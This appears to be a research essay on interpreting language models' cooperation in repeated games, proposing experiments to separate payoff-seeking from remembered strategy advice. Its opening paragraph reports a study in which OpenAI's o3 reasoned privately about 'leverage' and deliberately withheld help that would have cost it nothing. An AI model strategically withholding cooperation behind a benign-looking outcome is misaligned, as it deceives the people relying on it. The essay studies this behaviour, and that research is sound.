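Reasoning texts are more useful when researchers can check them against behavior. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which models could help others without losing anything, and analyzed 8,807 private thoughts that models wrote before acting. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, which fits deliberate withholding. GPT-4.1 mini showed almost no such intent but still did badly because it handled the task poorly. Judged by their results alone, both models could have seemed unwilling to cooperate.

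### The ambiguous last round

Backward induction, described earlier, is the argument for defecting in every round of a game of known length. A player needs only its first step to defect in the last round. A model that cooperates in that round may have taken this step and still preferred the joint outcome, or it may never have taken it.

In an experiment by De Melo and colleagues, models played 20 rounds with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. One of Gemini's explanations gives the number of rounds remaining, so it evidently had access to the game's length. Against generous opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of all 90 matches, while GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of all 90. Gemini 3 always cooperated with opponents that had a good reputation. When the reputation was bad, it cooperated more if the opponent's face had shown cooperative emotions.

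Claude scored perfectly in the harmony game, so it probably wasn't ignoring the payoffs. But a player can do well in that game by comparing the payoffs in any round, without noticing that the last round is different. Claude may also have been following Tit for Tat, which always returns a generous opponent's cooperation. Affonso's finding that the larger Claude models often cooperated in the last of ten rounds is ambiguous in the same way.

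Pal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defected in a single-round game but cooperated in the last of ten rounds. This makes a simple preference for the joint outcome less likely, because such a preference should apply in both cases. Either recall of the standard advice for each type of game or a preference for repaying a partner who has cooperated would explain the difference.

### Asking for the selfish move

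Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether a model knows which move has the highest payoff, then observing whether it plays that move. *Nicer Than Humans* set a precedent by asking models about the rules, the payoffs and the history of play before interpreting their behavior. Those questions test whether a model has understood the prompt, but not whether it knows that defecting has the higher payoff in the last round.

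In a better design, one copy of the model would receive the full history before a known last round and say which option would earn it more points. Another copy would receive the same history and simply play. The prompts would give no aim, and half would disguise the game. After each move, the researchers would ask whether the model recognized the game. The results would then point to different explanations:

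| Names the best-paying move? | What the model plays | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | Defects | It follows its own payoff |
| **Yes** | Cooperates whether or not it recognizes the game | It values the joint outcome or wants to reciprocate |
| **Yes** | Cooperates only when it recognizes the game | It recalls advice about the game |
| **No** | Cooperates | It fails to calculate |

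A model might be able to say which move would give it the highest score when asked, but not think of that move during play. To test for this, researchers could ask a third group of copies the question just before they play. If these copies cooperate much less than copies that weren't asked, many of the unasked copies had probably overlooked the selfish move. The question might also suggest that the model ought to maximize its score, so researchers should ask a fourth group which move gives the highest joint total instead. With about 100 differently worded prompts per group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 60% to 40%.

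Changing the payoffs would help to separate a preference from a remembered rule. Suppose that cooperating costs a player *c* points and gives the other *b* points, and that the player values each of the other's points at a fraction *a* of its own. The player should cooperate when:

*a × b > c*

With Axelrod's payoffs, a model that cooperates with a cooperator in the last round loses 2 points and gives the other player 3, so it will cooperate only if *a*, the weight it puts on its partner's points, is above two thirds. A model that cared somewhat less about its partner would defect, and would look entirely selfish in a single test. If researchers reduced the loss to half a point, the same model would cooperate as long as *a* was above one sixth. A model that was only repeating Tit for Tat would play the same way in both games.
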